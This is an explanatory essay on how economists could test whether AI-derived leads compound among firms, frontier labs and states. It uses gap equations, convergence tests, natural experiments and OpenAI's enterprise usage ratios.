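# Measuring whether AI-derived advantages compound across firms, labs and states

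## What it means for an AI advantage to compound

A retailer that forecasts demand with AI may hold less unsold stock than its rivals, an AI lab may have a better model than its competitors, and a country may have more of the chips and engineers that firms and labs need. Such an advantage compounds when being ahead makes the leader pull further ahead, as interest on savings earns more interest. Economists disagree about whether AI advantages compound, and the answer may differ between the firms that use AI, the labs that build it and the states that host both.

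Economists have asked for decades whether a competitor's lead tends to grow or shrink, and they call a growing lead in a research race "increasing dominance". Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) studied the question for two competing firms in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, and Cabral (2000) studied it for research races in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*. Theory alone doesn't settle it, because small changes in the assumptions reverse the result.

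### How a lead could feed itself

An AI advantage can compound when a firm uses AI to cut its costs or improve its product, then spends part of the resulting profit on more AI. A rival with thinner profits has less to spend. The leader must also want to invest more than the follower does, and *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) works out when that happens. If a software system cuts the cost of each unit sold by one dollar, it saves a million dollars a year for a firm that sells a million units, but only a hundred thousand for a firm that sells a hundred thousand, so it is worth more to the leader. Once the leader has installed the system and taken some of the follower's customers, the follower has even less reason to buy it. The argument requires that investing not cost leaders much more than it costs laggards, and it works most cleanly when firms don't look far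 ahead. Even then, a leader that outspends its rivals may not gain market share, because that requires further assumptions about demand.

Some business writers add data to this loop. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) describes firms run largely by autonomous AI systems, with every customer interaction improving them. It calls the result "compounding intelligence" and predicts that latecomers will find it harder and harder to catch up.

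For a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, the loop depends on compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs those models. A better model brings in revenue, which buys compute to build a still better model. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation" and that the cycle compounds. Six months later, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) added that the models help engineers cut the cost of serving customers, so the same chips can do more work. A company raising money has an incentive to describe itself this way. A rival can also run the same cycle, so the loop widens the gap between two labs only if being ahead earns the leader extra revenue, and extra compute, that the follower doesn't get.

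In a state's broader loop, compute and skilled people raise the country's output, and the extra output pays for more data centres and attracts more skilled people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same diagram for this loop as for the lab's, with national output in place of company revenue. They expect the state's loop to run more slowly than the lab's.

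### Large, lasting and compounding leads

The size of a lead is weak evidence that it compounds, though people often cite it as proof. Very unequal results appear where success breeds success, but *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) points out that they also appear where competitors differ in talent from the start and success doesn't lead to more success. Measuring who is ahead at a single point in time can't distinguish the two cases.

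A lead that lasts for years does not prove that an advantage compounds, because an outside cause, such as cheap electricity or an exclusive contract, may keep renewing the lead. A lead sustained this way is persistent but not compounding, because it does not itself produce further gains.

One equation separates these cases:

**gap next period = ρ × gap now + b**

The gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level minus that of the follower's, so equal percentage leads count equally. A gap of 0.20 means the leader is about 22% ahead. The term ρ (rho) is how much of today's gap carries over into the next period, after all feedback and leakage. The term b is the outside push, which arrives each period whatever the size of the gap.

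When b is zero, the gap compounds if ρ is above 1, meaning it grows by a larger amount each period. It stays the same if ρ is exactly 1 and shrinks towards zero if ρ is below 1. The last case is catch-up, in which followers improve faster than leaders. Here is how a starting gap of 0.20 changes over ten periods.

| ρ | b | Gap after ten periods | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.52 | Compounding |
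| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | The gap neither grows nor fades |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.07 | Catch-up |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Persistent lead |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.40 | A growing gap without compounding |

In the fourth row, the follower closes a tenth of the gap each period, which is 0.02, and the outside push adds 0.02 back. The lead therefore stays at 0.20 as long as the push continues, and would start to fade as soon as it stopped. Someone who watched the lead for a decade might well conclude, wrongly, that it sustains itself.

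The last row is more misleading because the gap doubles in ten periods even though ρ is below 1. This happens because the outside push is strong and the gap starts below its resting level of 0.50. The gap grows by less each time, by 0.030 in the first period and 0.027 in the second. With ρ at 1.1 and no push, it grows by more each time, by 0.020 in the first period and 0.022 in the second. Telling these two patterns apart in a short, noisy series requires statistical tests.

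When b is negative and ρ is above 1, the starting size of a gap determines whether it grows or closes. If ρ is 1.1 and outside forces take 0.02 off the gap each period, a gap of exactly 0.20 stays the same, a gap of 0.25 keeps growing and a gap of 0.15 closes. A finding of catch-up among near-equals therefore wouldn't rule out compounding where gaps are larger.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a version of this equation to two rival states building AI. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of a technology and the skill to use it beyond the first users. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the leader advances at a steady speed, faster than the follower's own research, the gap approaches a constant size, which is a persistent lead. That size equals the difference between the two speeds divided by the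 share that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's scenario diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap a month, which corresponds to a monthly ρ of about 0.9. This figure comes from assumptions chosen to fit a scenario, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not an empirical measurement.

Gan also distinguishes the gap from two measures of time. The lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In the scenario, the follower's lag is six months but its catch-up time is twelve, because it has less and less to copy as the gap narrows and must close the last part through its own slower research.

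### Loop gain

The loop gain is the product of the strengths of a loop's links, and it shows whether the loop is strong enough to make a lead compound. Economists express each link's strength as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

Suppose a lab's model is 10% better than its rival's. Say that this brings in 20% more revenue, that the revenue buys 20% more compute, and that the compute makes the next model 5% better. The links are then 2, 1 and 0.25, and their product, the loop gain, is 0.5. The original 10% advantage adds another 5%, which adds 2.5%, and so on, until the total settles at about 20%. The feedback doubles the lead, but the lead still stops growing. At a gain of 0.9 the total would be about 100%, but it would take many more rounds to reach, and for most of them the growth would look much like a runaway. Above 1, every round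 is larger than the last and the total never settles. With a gain of 1.1, for example, the 10% is followed by 11%, then 12.1%.

Loop gain and ρ are two ways to measure the same process. Suppose an outside push adds 0.01 to the gap each period while rivals close a tenth of it. Without a loop, the gap settles at 0.10, where the tenth lost equals the 0.01 added. If the leader's reinvestment adds back 5% of the gap each period, the net loss falls to 5%, ρ is 0.95, and the gap settles at 0.20. The loop gain is the 5% added back divided by the 10% lost, or 0.5, which again doubles the lead. If reinvestment adds back more than 10%, both ρ and the loop gain exceed 1.

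Research on AI that improves AI also uses a threshold of 1, but there it concerns the pace of progress and is easy to misread as a test of whether rivals drift apart. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress speeds up by itself, with people and chips held constant. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small improvement grows or fades over successive development cycles, and compares how much AI helps research with how fast research gets harder.

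If two identical labs are sealed off from each other, accelerating progress also widens the percentage gap between them, even if the follower retraces the leader's path with a constant six-month lag. But real labs aren't sealed off. Burtsev notes that they observe competitors, reuse software, hire from a common labour market and sometimes use the same tools. In a made-up example, each lab's improvement returns to it with a strength of 0.7 and reaches its rival with a strength of 0.4. An improvement that both labs share comes back with a strength of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the industry as a whole accelerates. A difference between them comes back with a strength of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the gap fades quickly. An AI boom can therefore feed itself while laggards catch up.

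### What pulls the gap back

Diminishing returns weaken the loop from inside because the easiest improvements come first. Athey and Schmutzler note that leaders may run out of things to learn while followers still have plenty. In Burtsev's model, this can end self-amplification because research eventually gets harder faster than AI can speed it up. A gain above 1 this year may therefore not last into next year.

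Imitation helps followers catch up, and so do engineers who take their know-how to a new employer. Suppliers may matter even more for ordinary firms. If a cloud company sells the same AI tools to everyone at the same price, having them gives no firm a lead, and any remaining advantage must come from using them better. Some leads also have an arithmetic limit. A firm with 60% of a market can't double its share, so its market share must eventually stop compounding even if its technical lead keeps growing.

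Followers can also jump ahead. A radical innovation may be worth more to a laggard than to a leader whose existing product already earns well. But in Cabral's two-player model, being behind can also lead a firm to make worse research bets. The laggard gains nothing by copying the leader's bets, since both then succeed or fail together, so it has an incentive to try a different path even when that path is less promising. When the paths are almost equally promising and the leader is well ahead, this makes the gap grow on average, even though both firms spend the same amount.

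### Snowball or spread

An AI lead could plausibly compound for three reasons. Developing an advanced model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs little, which favours developers that are already large. Users generate data that improves the product, and AI now helps build its successors. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that such feedback could give a handful of companies definitive advantages. It also warns that countries with an early lead may strengthen it if learning accumulates and returns rise with scale.

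Others expect AI to spread as electricity and computing did. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, notes that most of the gains from electricity arose in the industries that used it rather than in the electricity business. Small firms can now rent AI capabilities that only large organisations could once afford, and Zeytoon-Nejad calls this a "democratization effect" that competes with a "concentration effect". On this view early adopters gain first and the rest follow, though that could take a long time. A 2026 briefing from Brookings, an American think tank, says general-purpose technologies spread gradually because firms have to reorganise and train people before the benefits show up.

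The two expectations often concern different gaps, so they conflict less than they seem to. Leads could compound among the labs while their tools spread evenly among the firms that buy them, or the labs could stay close together while a few well-run customers move further ahead of the rest.

For competition authorities, the difference affects when to intervene and what to target. The OECD brief notes that early intervention may hamper innovation, while late intervention may come after concentration is entrenched. If ρ is below 1 and an exclusive contract is sustaining the lead, ending the contract is enough for the gap to close. If ρ is above 1, a one-off correction that halves the gap only delays its growth. At a ρ of 1.1, the gap would return to its original size in about seven periods, so an authority would have to weaken a link in the loop itself.

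Inequality also depends on whether gains from AI spread or compound. Gains that spread can raise pay and output across many firms, while compounding gains would go to a few companies, their shareholders and perhaps their staff.

If AI advantages compound between states, falling behind even briefly would be very damaging, and the case against slowing down alone would be stronger. Gan starts from the fear that a government which restrains its own industry hands the lead to a rival. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Brookings summarises, argues that economic power can come from using a general-purpose technology effectively across the whole economy. A state without the best models could then still gain more from AI than the state that invented it.

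## Choosing a measure of the gap and testing whether it feeds itself

To estimate ρ, the share of today's gap that carries over into the next period, a researcher first has to choose whose gap to study, what to measure, which scale to use and how long to measure for. These choices can determine whether the gap appears to widen or close.

A researcher can pick the leading firms once and follow them, or pick new leaders every year. In the second case, the gap between the top and the middle can grow even if no firm keeps its lead. Compounding is a claim about particular firms, labs or states, so a test has to follow the same ones over time. It also has to account for those that close, because the average follower seems to improve when the weakest go bankrupt.

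The choice of outcome can also change the apparent reason a gap closes. *Convergence of firm-level productivity, globalisation, information technology, and competition* (Chevalier, Lecat and Oulton, 2009) uses the tax returns of about 282,000 French firms from 1991 to 2004. Gaps in output per worker closed mainly because the least productive firms caught up, probably by buying equipment or shedding staff, while gaps in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) closed mainly because the leaders slipped back.

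### Difference, ratio, logarithm or lag

The choice of scale causes the most confusion. Suppose a leader's output grows by 10% in the first year, then by 20%, 30% and 40%, and a follower's output grows at the same rates one year later.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio | Log gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1 year |
| 2 | 132.0 | 110.0 | 22.0 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 1 year |
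| 3 | 171.6 | 132.0 | 39.6 | 1.30 | 0.26 | 1 year |
| 4 | 240.2 | 171.6 | 68.6 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 1 year |

The lag does not change, while the log gap more than triples. Two analysts using these measures could even correctly report opposite trends. If the follower had cut its lag to nine months by year four, one analyst would report that the follower was catching up, while the other would report a widening gap, because the leader would be about 29% ahead, up from 10% in year one.

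Plain differences have a worse problem. If two firms both grow by 20% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same, but the dollar gap between them also grows by 20% a year. Someone who ran the gap equation on dollars would get a ρ of 1.2 and conclude that the lead compounds. The same would happen in any growing industry. Logarithms avoid this because the difference in logs stays constant when both firms grow at the same rate.

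Logarithms work badly, though, for quantities that have a ceiling. Say 10% of large firms and 5% of small firms use AI, and some years later the figures are 60% and 42%. The difference has grown from 5 points to 18, while the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.4. Yet both pairs of figures are consistent with small firms following the same S-shaped adoption curve as large firms, with an unchanged delay, so the time lag is often the least misleading measure for adoption rates.

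The choice of period needs as much care. A short period may cover only the time when the eventual winners are still paying to reorganise, and so show them falling behind. The starting date can also bias the result. A series that starts just after one lab's big release starts with an unusually large gap, which will probably shrink whatever the underlying trend.

### Do laggards grow faster, and does the spread shrink?

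Economists have two standard tests of whether poor regions catch up with rich ones, and both work for firms and labs. *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence* (Young, Higgins and Levy, 2008) compares them. Beta-convergence occurs when those who start lower grow faster, and sigma-convergence occurs when the spread across the whole group shrinks. In the simplest version of the beta test, β is the share of the gap that closes each period, so it equals 1 − ρ, and a β of 0.1 corresponds to a ρ of 0.9.

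It seems obvious that if laggards grow faster, the spread must shrink. It needn't, because new shocks push firms apart while the old gaps are closing. Young and colleagues show how the two forces combine, with the spread measured as the variance of the logarithms:

**spread next period = (1 − β)² × spread now + variance of new shocks**

Suppose β is 0.1, meaning firms close a tenth of their distance from the average each year. The spread starts at 0.10, and each year's shocks have a variance of 0.04. In the first year, the old spread shrinks to 0.081, the shocks add 0.04, and the new spread is 0.121. The spread keeps rising until it settles at about 0.21, roughly double its starting value, even though firms keep moving toward the average.

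Something like this happened across American counties between 1970 and 1998. Poorer counties grew faster than richer ones, at a rate that would close 2% to 7% of the gap each year, depending on the estimation method. Yet the standard deviation of log income across 3,058 counties rose from 0.273 to 0.289. The spread among counties within a state grew significantly in 24 states and shrank significantly in two.

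A spread can also widen because firms are heading for different levels. Two firms may start out equal, but one has much better managers and so can reach a higher level. The gap between them then widens as each firm approaches its own level. If AI raises that level more for some firms than for others, the spread among them will grow for a while without any feedback.

Averages can also hide a small group that is pulling ahead. The distribution of county incomes developed a long tail on the rich side, and Young and colleagues suggest that most counties may have been converging while a minority pulled away. A test that gives every firm the same ρ would miss a handful of AI leaders pulling away from the rest.

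The French firms showed the same mixture. The median firm in the least productive tenth closed half the distance to its target level in under four years, yet the spread in productivity still grew, especially after 2000. Chevalier and colleagues also estimated the speed of catch-up for each year, and found that it fell through the 1990s because firms in the top tenth had begun to grow faster relative to the rest. This is better evidence of something like compounding than the wider spread, since it concerns the growth of firms that were already ahead. But catch-up slowed most where computers and software were most widely adopted, so the cause could be an outside change that happened to favour productive firms. The French data covered that technology only by industry, so they can't show whether the leading firms were the ones using it.

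In this model the spread can shrink only if laggards are catching up, so a shrinking spread is good evidence of catch-up. A growing spread is much more ambiguous, because it can result either from a ρ above 1 or from ordinary shocks to a group that started out unusually close together.

### Catch-up that never happened

Testing whether laggards grow faster doesn't reliably show whether a gap is closing, a flaw statisticians have known about since Francis Galton compared the heights of fathers and sons. Tall fathers tended to have sons shorter than themselves, but that didn't mean heights were converging, since tall sons also tended to have fathers shorter than themselves.

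To see how the flaw works with firms, suppose true productivity never changes and has a variance of 1 across firms. Each year's measurement adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.5, perhaps from a lucky contract or an accounting quirk. Measured productivity then has a variance of 1.5, of which only two thirds reflects real differences. Firms that score 1.5 above the average this year have a true lead of only 1.0 on average, because most of them had a lucky year. Next year they will score 1.0 above the average, on average, so their measured lead will shrink by a third even though no firm has caught up.

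A researcher who fitted the gap equation to these two years would estimate ρ at 0.67 when its true value is 1. If the true ρ were 1.1, the estimate would be about 0.73, so a compounding lead would look like rapid catch-up.

Choosing the winners at the end of the period produces the opposite error. Firms that score 1.5 this year scored only 1.0 on average last year, so their lead seems to have grown by half. Anyone who traces the rise of today's most successful AI users will find the same pattern, even if no firm has changed.

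*Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) retells the case that made this error famous among economists. In a book published in the early 1930s, Horace Secrist grouped businesses by their first-year results, found that the groups drew together over time, and took this as evidence that firms were becoming more alike. The statistician Harold Hotelling replied that grouping the same businesses by their final-year results would make the groups spread apart.

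Almost sixty years later, Friedman found two groups of distinguished economists making the same mistake. When they plotted the growth of 16 industrial countries against their productivity in 1950, the countries that started low had grown faster. A plot of growth against productivity in 1979 showed no such relation, except for Japan and the United States. A separate chart showed that the spread between the 16 countries had shrunk, so they had converged, but the chart of growth against 1950 productivity couldn't establish that.

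Quah (1993), in *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis*, took the criticism further by showing that a regression of growth on starting level can give a coefficient of either sign while the distribution of incomes does not change. Quah's more direct methods suggested that countries' incomes were diverging.

Hotelling and Friedman preferred to look at the spread among individual firms or countries. In the example, the spread is 1.5 in both years, which correctly indicates no change. The regression can still be useful if it compares growth with the final level, a suggestion of Friedman's that Cannon and Duck (2000) defend in *Galton's Fallacy and Economic Convergence*. Noise makes firms that finish high look as though they grew fast, so if those firms turn out to have grown more slowly than the rest, the spread must have narrowed.

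The spread has its own weakness, which Friedman credits to the economist Moses Abramovitz. The measured spread shrinks when measurement improves, even if the firms themselves don't change. In the example, cutting the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the spread from 1.5 to 1.25. Statistics on AI use are new and likely to improve, so some of the apparent catch-up in the coming years may only reflect better data.

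A researcher can rank firms on one year's results and start measuring the gap the year after, once the luck that affected their rank has passed. In the example, the lead is then 1.0 at both the start and the end. Measuring a third year also helps. A fall caused by noise happens only once, so the lead drops from 1.5 to 1.0 and stays there, whereas real catch-up at the same rate would reduce it further, to 0.67. If the luck lasts longer, as with a three-year contract, the researcher has to wait longer before measuring.

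### Feedback, or just a better firm?

Even if the measurements are good, a leader may keep its lead year after year because it is better managed. Good managers may also adopt AI sooner, so people mistakenly credit AI with an advantage that existed before adoption. Economists call this a selection effect.

An early draft of *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2016) cites an estimate that a producer's productivity has a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next. A ρ of 0.8 would produce this figure, but so would permanent differences with a variance of 1 and yearly noise with a variance of 0.25, with no process linking one year to the next. Correlations over longer intervals help to distinguish the two. If 80% of a lead carries over each year, the correlation falls to 0.64 after two years and 0.33 after five, whereas it stays at 0.8 if the differences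 are permanent.

A better-managed firm may also improve faster every year, which acts as a large b in the gap equation. A researcher can allow for this by giving every firm its own baseline. But Chevalier and colleagues point out that the usual way of including baselines understates how much of a lead carries over, while leaving them out overstates it, because permanent differences between firms are counted as persistence. Estimating it both ways gives a range that should contain the true value, though the range can be wide with only a few years of data.

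### Leads that nobody earned

A much better approach is to study a lead created by an outside event that gave an advantage to some firms but not to similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how good they are. The researcher then tracks the gap between the two groups. If the event was a one-time boost and the gap keeps growing, something inside the firms is widening it. If the gap shrinks, ρ is below 1.

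The Marshall Plan provided such an event. In the early 1950s the United States offered small and medium-sized Italian manufacturers trips for their managers to learn American methods, subsidised loans for American machines, or both. In 1952, after officials had reviewed the applications, the US government unexpectedly cut the budget, and only firms in five small provinces got what they had asked for. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compares these firms with applicants excluded by the cut. The records cover 6,065 eligible firms, from five years before the programme to fifteen years after it. Before the programme, the two groups were similar in size and productivity and were growing at similar rates.

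Sending managers to America raised a firm's productivity by 15% within a year, according to Giorcelli's own summary for Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*. The advantage kept growing, reaching 49.3% after fifteen years. Firms that received only machines gained gradually for about ten years and then stopped. A study that ended after five years would have found both advantages growing and missed that one would later stop.

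There are signs that the advantage fed itself. Firms that did better could borrow more easily, and they used the money to invest. In the 2016 draft, the trips raised investment rates by 43.5% over the fifteen years. Diffusion did very little to offset this. Fifteen years later, 88% of the managers who had travelled were still at the same firm, and neighbouring firms had hardly benefited.

Even so, the result doesn't prove that ρ was above 1. In logarithms, the advantage grew from 0.14 to 0.40, which would require a ρ of about 1.08 if nothing else was adding to it. But the trained firms went on using the new methods, which may have kept adding to their advantage. An initial jump of 0.14 followed by a further 0.0325 a year, with a ρ of only 0.95, would produce the same final advantage. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether the yearly gains were getting larger or smaller.

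Two possible sources of error look less serious. Firms that never applied did no better in the provinces that kept the programme than similar firms did elsewhere, so the benefit probably doesn't come from those provinces prospering anyway. Survival rates also differed, with 90% of the trained firms lasting fifteen years against 68% of the excluded firms. If the excluded firms that survived were the stronger ones, comparing survivors understates the benefit.

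In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) used random assignment to create an AI lead among 515 fast-growing startups. All of the startups received AI models, credits to run them and technical training. A randomly selected group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. Since all the startups had the same tools, the group's lead came from knowing where to use them.

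The experiment establishes the first link of a possible loop, from better use of AI to more revenue. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, the programme lasted ten weeks, which is too short to see whether the extra revenue produces a further lead. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. This doesn't show that the strongest startups gained the most, because the percentiles rank startups by their results after the programme, and those at the top may not have been ahead before it.

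Taking AI away tests its effect as well as handing it out does. When Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for four weeks in spring 2023, Italian programmers lost it overnight, regardless of their skill or when they had adopted it. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy, France and Portugal. They compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut a measure of coding output by 6.4%.

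Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban and found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that this group gained most from having it. The results most likely differ because Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it began, and few programming projects are finished in four days.

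Both studies measure the value of access to AI. Testing for compounding requires looking at what happens after access returns. A month without AI that left programmers permanently behind would suggest a ρ close to 1, but if they have caught up by summer, ρ is well below 1. Four weeks of follow-up is short for this test, and hobbyists and volunteers on GitHub don't reinvest profits as competing firms do.

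Cutting off a country's supplies doesn't work as a larger version of the same experiment, for two reasons. First, the United States restricted chip exports to China because it saw China as its main rival in AI, so the restrictions didn't come from outside the race. Second, whoever loses the supply changes strategy. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and other things were changing at the time. But if the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open models, the later gap reflects their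 new strategy as well as their loss of chips.

Companies often introduce a tool to one office or region at a time. If the order is arbitrary, the rollout can serve as a test. Bonabi and colleagues warn that when users start at different dates, averaging across them can bias the result, since the early ones have had longer to benefit. This bias is a particular problem when testing for compounding, because if the benefit grows with time, comparing late offices with early ones makes the tool look less useful than it is. It is safer to compare them with offices that don't have the tool yet.

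### How little a short series can show

Most data on generative AI cover only a few years, and two years of quarterly figures give nine readings, including the starting value. A gap that starts at 0.20 shrinks to 0.13 after eight quarters if ρ is 0.95 and grows to 0.30 if ρ is 1.05.

Suppose each quarterly reading is typically off by about 0.10. The slope of a straight line fitted to the nine readings would then have a standard error of about 0.013 a quarter. The true trends are a fall of 0.008 and a rise of 0.012 a quarter, so neither could be reliably distinguished from a flat line. Lasting shocks to the gap itself can also obscure the trend. If a typical shock is 0.05 a quarter, the shocks would typically move the gap by about 0.14 over eight quarters, nearly as much as the 0.16 that separates the two outcomes.

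Waiting until the series doubles to sixteen quarters cuts the standard error of the trend by more than half. It also gives ρ more time to change. Studying more pairs of leaders and followers is better where possible, because with a hundred independent pairs the standard error of the average trend is a tenth of that for a single pair. Researchers can find hundreds of pairs among firms, but there are only a few frontier labs and fewer leading states. Firms that rent the same AI model also share its improvements and outages, so a hundred pairs of firms may carry much less information than a hundred independent pairs.

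A study of so few competitors will often find no significant widening, and reporting this as catch-up would be a mistake. It is more useful to publish the range of ρ that the data allow. If that range is 0.9 to 1.1 a quarter, the gap could be halving in under seven quarters or doubling in a little over seven.

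## Measuring the gap between leading and lagging firms

AI suppliers know each month how much their customers use, but statistical agencies publish data on firms' output only years later. Figures therefore already exist on the gap in AI use between leading and lagging firms, but there are hardly any yet on the gap in output that may result.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the top tenth of the company's business customers generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical customers did in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June. Output tokens are the word fragments that a model writes.

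### What a rise from 2.6 to 8.3 means

OpenAI re-ranks its customers every month by output tokens per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms", so a company can be a frontier firm in January and a typical one in June.

Suppose that use per person is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and take the 95th percentile, the midpoint of the top tenth, to stand for the whole group. That percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so:

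**log standard deviation = ln(ratio) ÷ 1.645**

A ratio of 2.6 gives a standard deviation of about 0.58, and a ratio of 8.3 gives about 1.29. If OpenAI compared the averages of the two groups instead, the standard deviations would be about 0.53 and 1.13. Either way, the spread in AI use roughly doubled in five months.

The ratio could have risen just as much without any firm staying ahead, if chance alone decided each firm's use every month and the swings were larger in June than in January. At the other extreme, if the order of the firms never changed, every firm's log distance from the median grew 2.2-fold, which is a ρ of about 1.17 a month. Between these extremes, the share of a January lead that carried over to June is 2.2 times the correlation between firms' log use in the two months, so it exceeds 1 only if that correlation is above about 0.45.

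Company habits usually last longer than five months, so a correlation above 0.45 is quite plausible. OpenAI has the records to calculate the correlation, but its report gives only the ratios.

OpenAI's earlier ratios are smaller, partly because they measure different things. *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) counted messages per seat, or paid account. Five months later, *B2B Signals* (2026) switched to tokens per worker and compared the firm at the 95th percentile with the firm at the 50th.

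| Published | Leaders | Compared with | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "Frontier firms" | The median | Messages per seat | 2 |
| May 2026 | 95th percentile | 50th percentile | Tokens per worker | 2 in April 2025, 3.5 a year later |
| August 2026 | Top tenth each month | 45th to 55th percentiles | Output tokens per active user | 2.6 in January 2026, 8.3 in June |

The formula converts the May ratios into log standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.76. In date order with the August figures, the series is 0.42, 0.58, 0.76 and 1.29. It rises faster towards the end, as a compounding gap would, but it switches between workers and active users, and a firm with many idle accounts could rank low on one measure and high on the other.

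### Agents can produce the same jump

The arrival of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks instead of answering one question at a time, may explain most of the jump without any feedback. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.3% of users in organisations used Codex, OpenAI's agent, in the four weeks to June 11, 2026, but that Codex produced 63.3% of all output tokens generated for users in organisations. Those shares imply that the average Codex user generated eight to ten times as many tokens with it as the average ChatGPT user did by chatting.

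In a made-up example with one leading and one lagging firm, each employee generates 1 unit of tokens by chatting, and those who use agents generate another 10. The lagging firm adopts agents exactly as the leading firm did, one stage later.

| Stage | Leader's staff using agents | Follower's staff using agents | Leader's tokens per user | Follower's tokens per user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
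| 1 | 5% | 0% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 5% | 8.0 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 10.5 | 8.0 | 1.3 |

Someone who stopped measuring at the second stage would see the ratio more than triple, even though the follower never falls further behind in time. OpenAI's departments followed a similar pattern. In January 2026 its engineers did more than half of their AI work through Codex, while the legal and recruiting staff barely used it. The share in those departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, a faster switch than the engineers had made. But OpenAI ran training sessions and put no limits on use, so separate companies may take much longer to copy one another.

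A few heavy users can also change a firm's rank. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, whereas employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. In a small company, one or two such people could lift the firm into the top tenth of firms.

Token counts measure AI use, not output. An agent that fails and tries again generates more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. OpenAI concedes that a long response may add little value, and treats token volume as a proxy for how much work employees hand over to AI.

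OpenAI has described the gap both as a compounding advantage and as part of diffusion. In May, its *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* said that "the frontier advantage is beginning to compound". In August, Capelouto (2026) reports in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, compared the gap to the early internet, when first adopters surged ahead and the rest caught up once the gains were proven. The published ratios fit both accounts. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make customers worry about using too little AI, because it sells tokens.

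### Who adopts, and how much they use

Companies that lead in AI use were often ahead before they adopted it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched ChatGPT Enterprise customers to the financial accounts of American public companies. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, against $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest.

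By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, adopters had also invested more per employee in research, software and overheads such as management and marketing, so there is a clear selection effect.

Among adopters, however, a company with twice as many employees generated roughly 37% fewer tokens per employee. Messages per active user hardly varied with company size, so large companies seem to have a smaller share of employees using AI, rather than employees who each use it less. Many large companies would therefore rank as laggards by tokens per employee, but might not by tokens per active user.

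Growth among existing customers gives a weak test of whether experience compounds. Total output tokens rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Firms that had already adopted by June 2025 increased their output nearly fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth. Growth sped up in early 2026 for all groups, regardless of when they had adopted. If firms improved mainly by learning from their own use, earlier adopters should have sped up sooner. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the shared timing to developments that affected customers broadly. A better model or a new feature could have this effect, and would count as an outside push, the b in the gap equation. Group averages can still hide a few firms whose lead does compound.

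All of these figures come from OpenAI, which employs or pays everyone who wrote the study. The figures leave out AI that firms buy from other suppliers, so a bank that moved its programmers to a rival's agent would look like a laggard in OpenAI's records even if it used more AI than before.

Government surveys avoid that problem because they ask about AI from any supplier. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and gives these rates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

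| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

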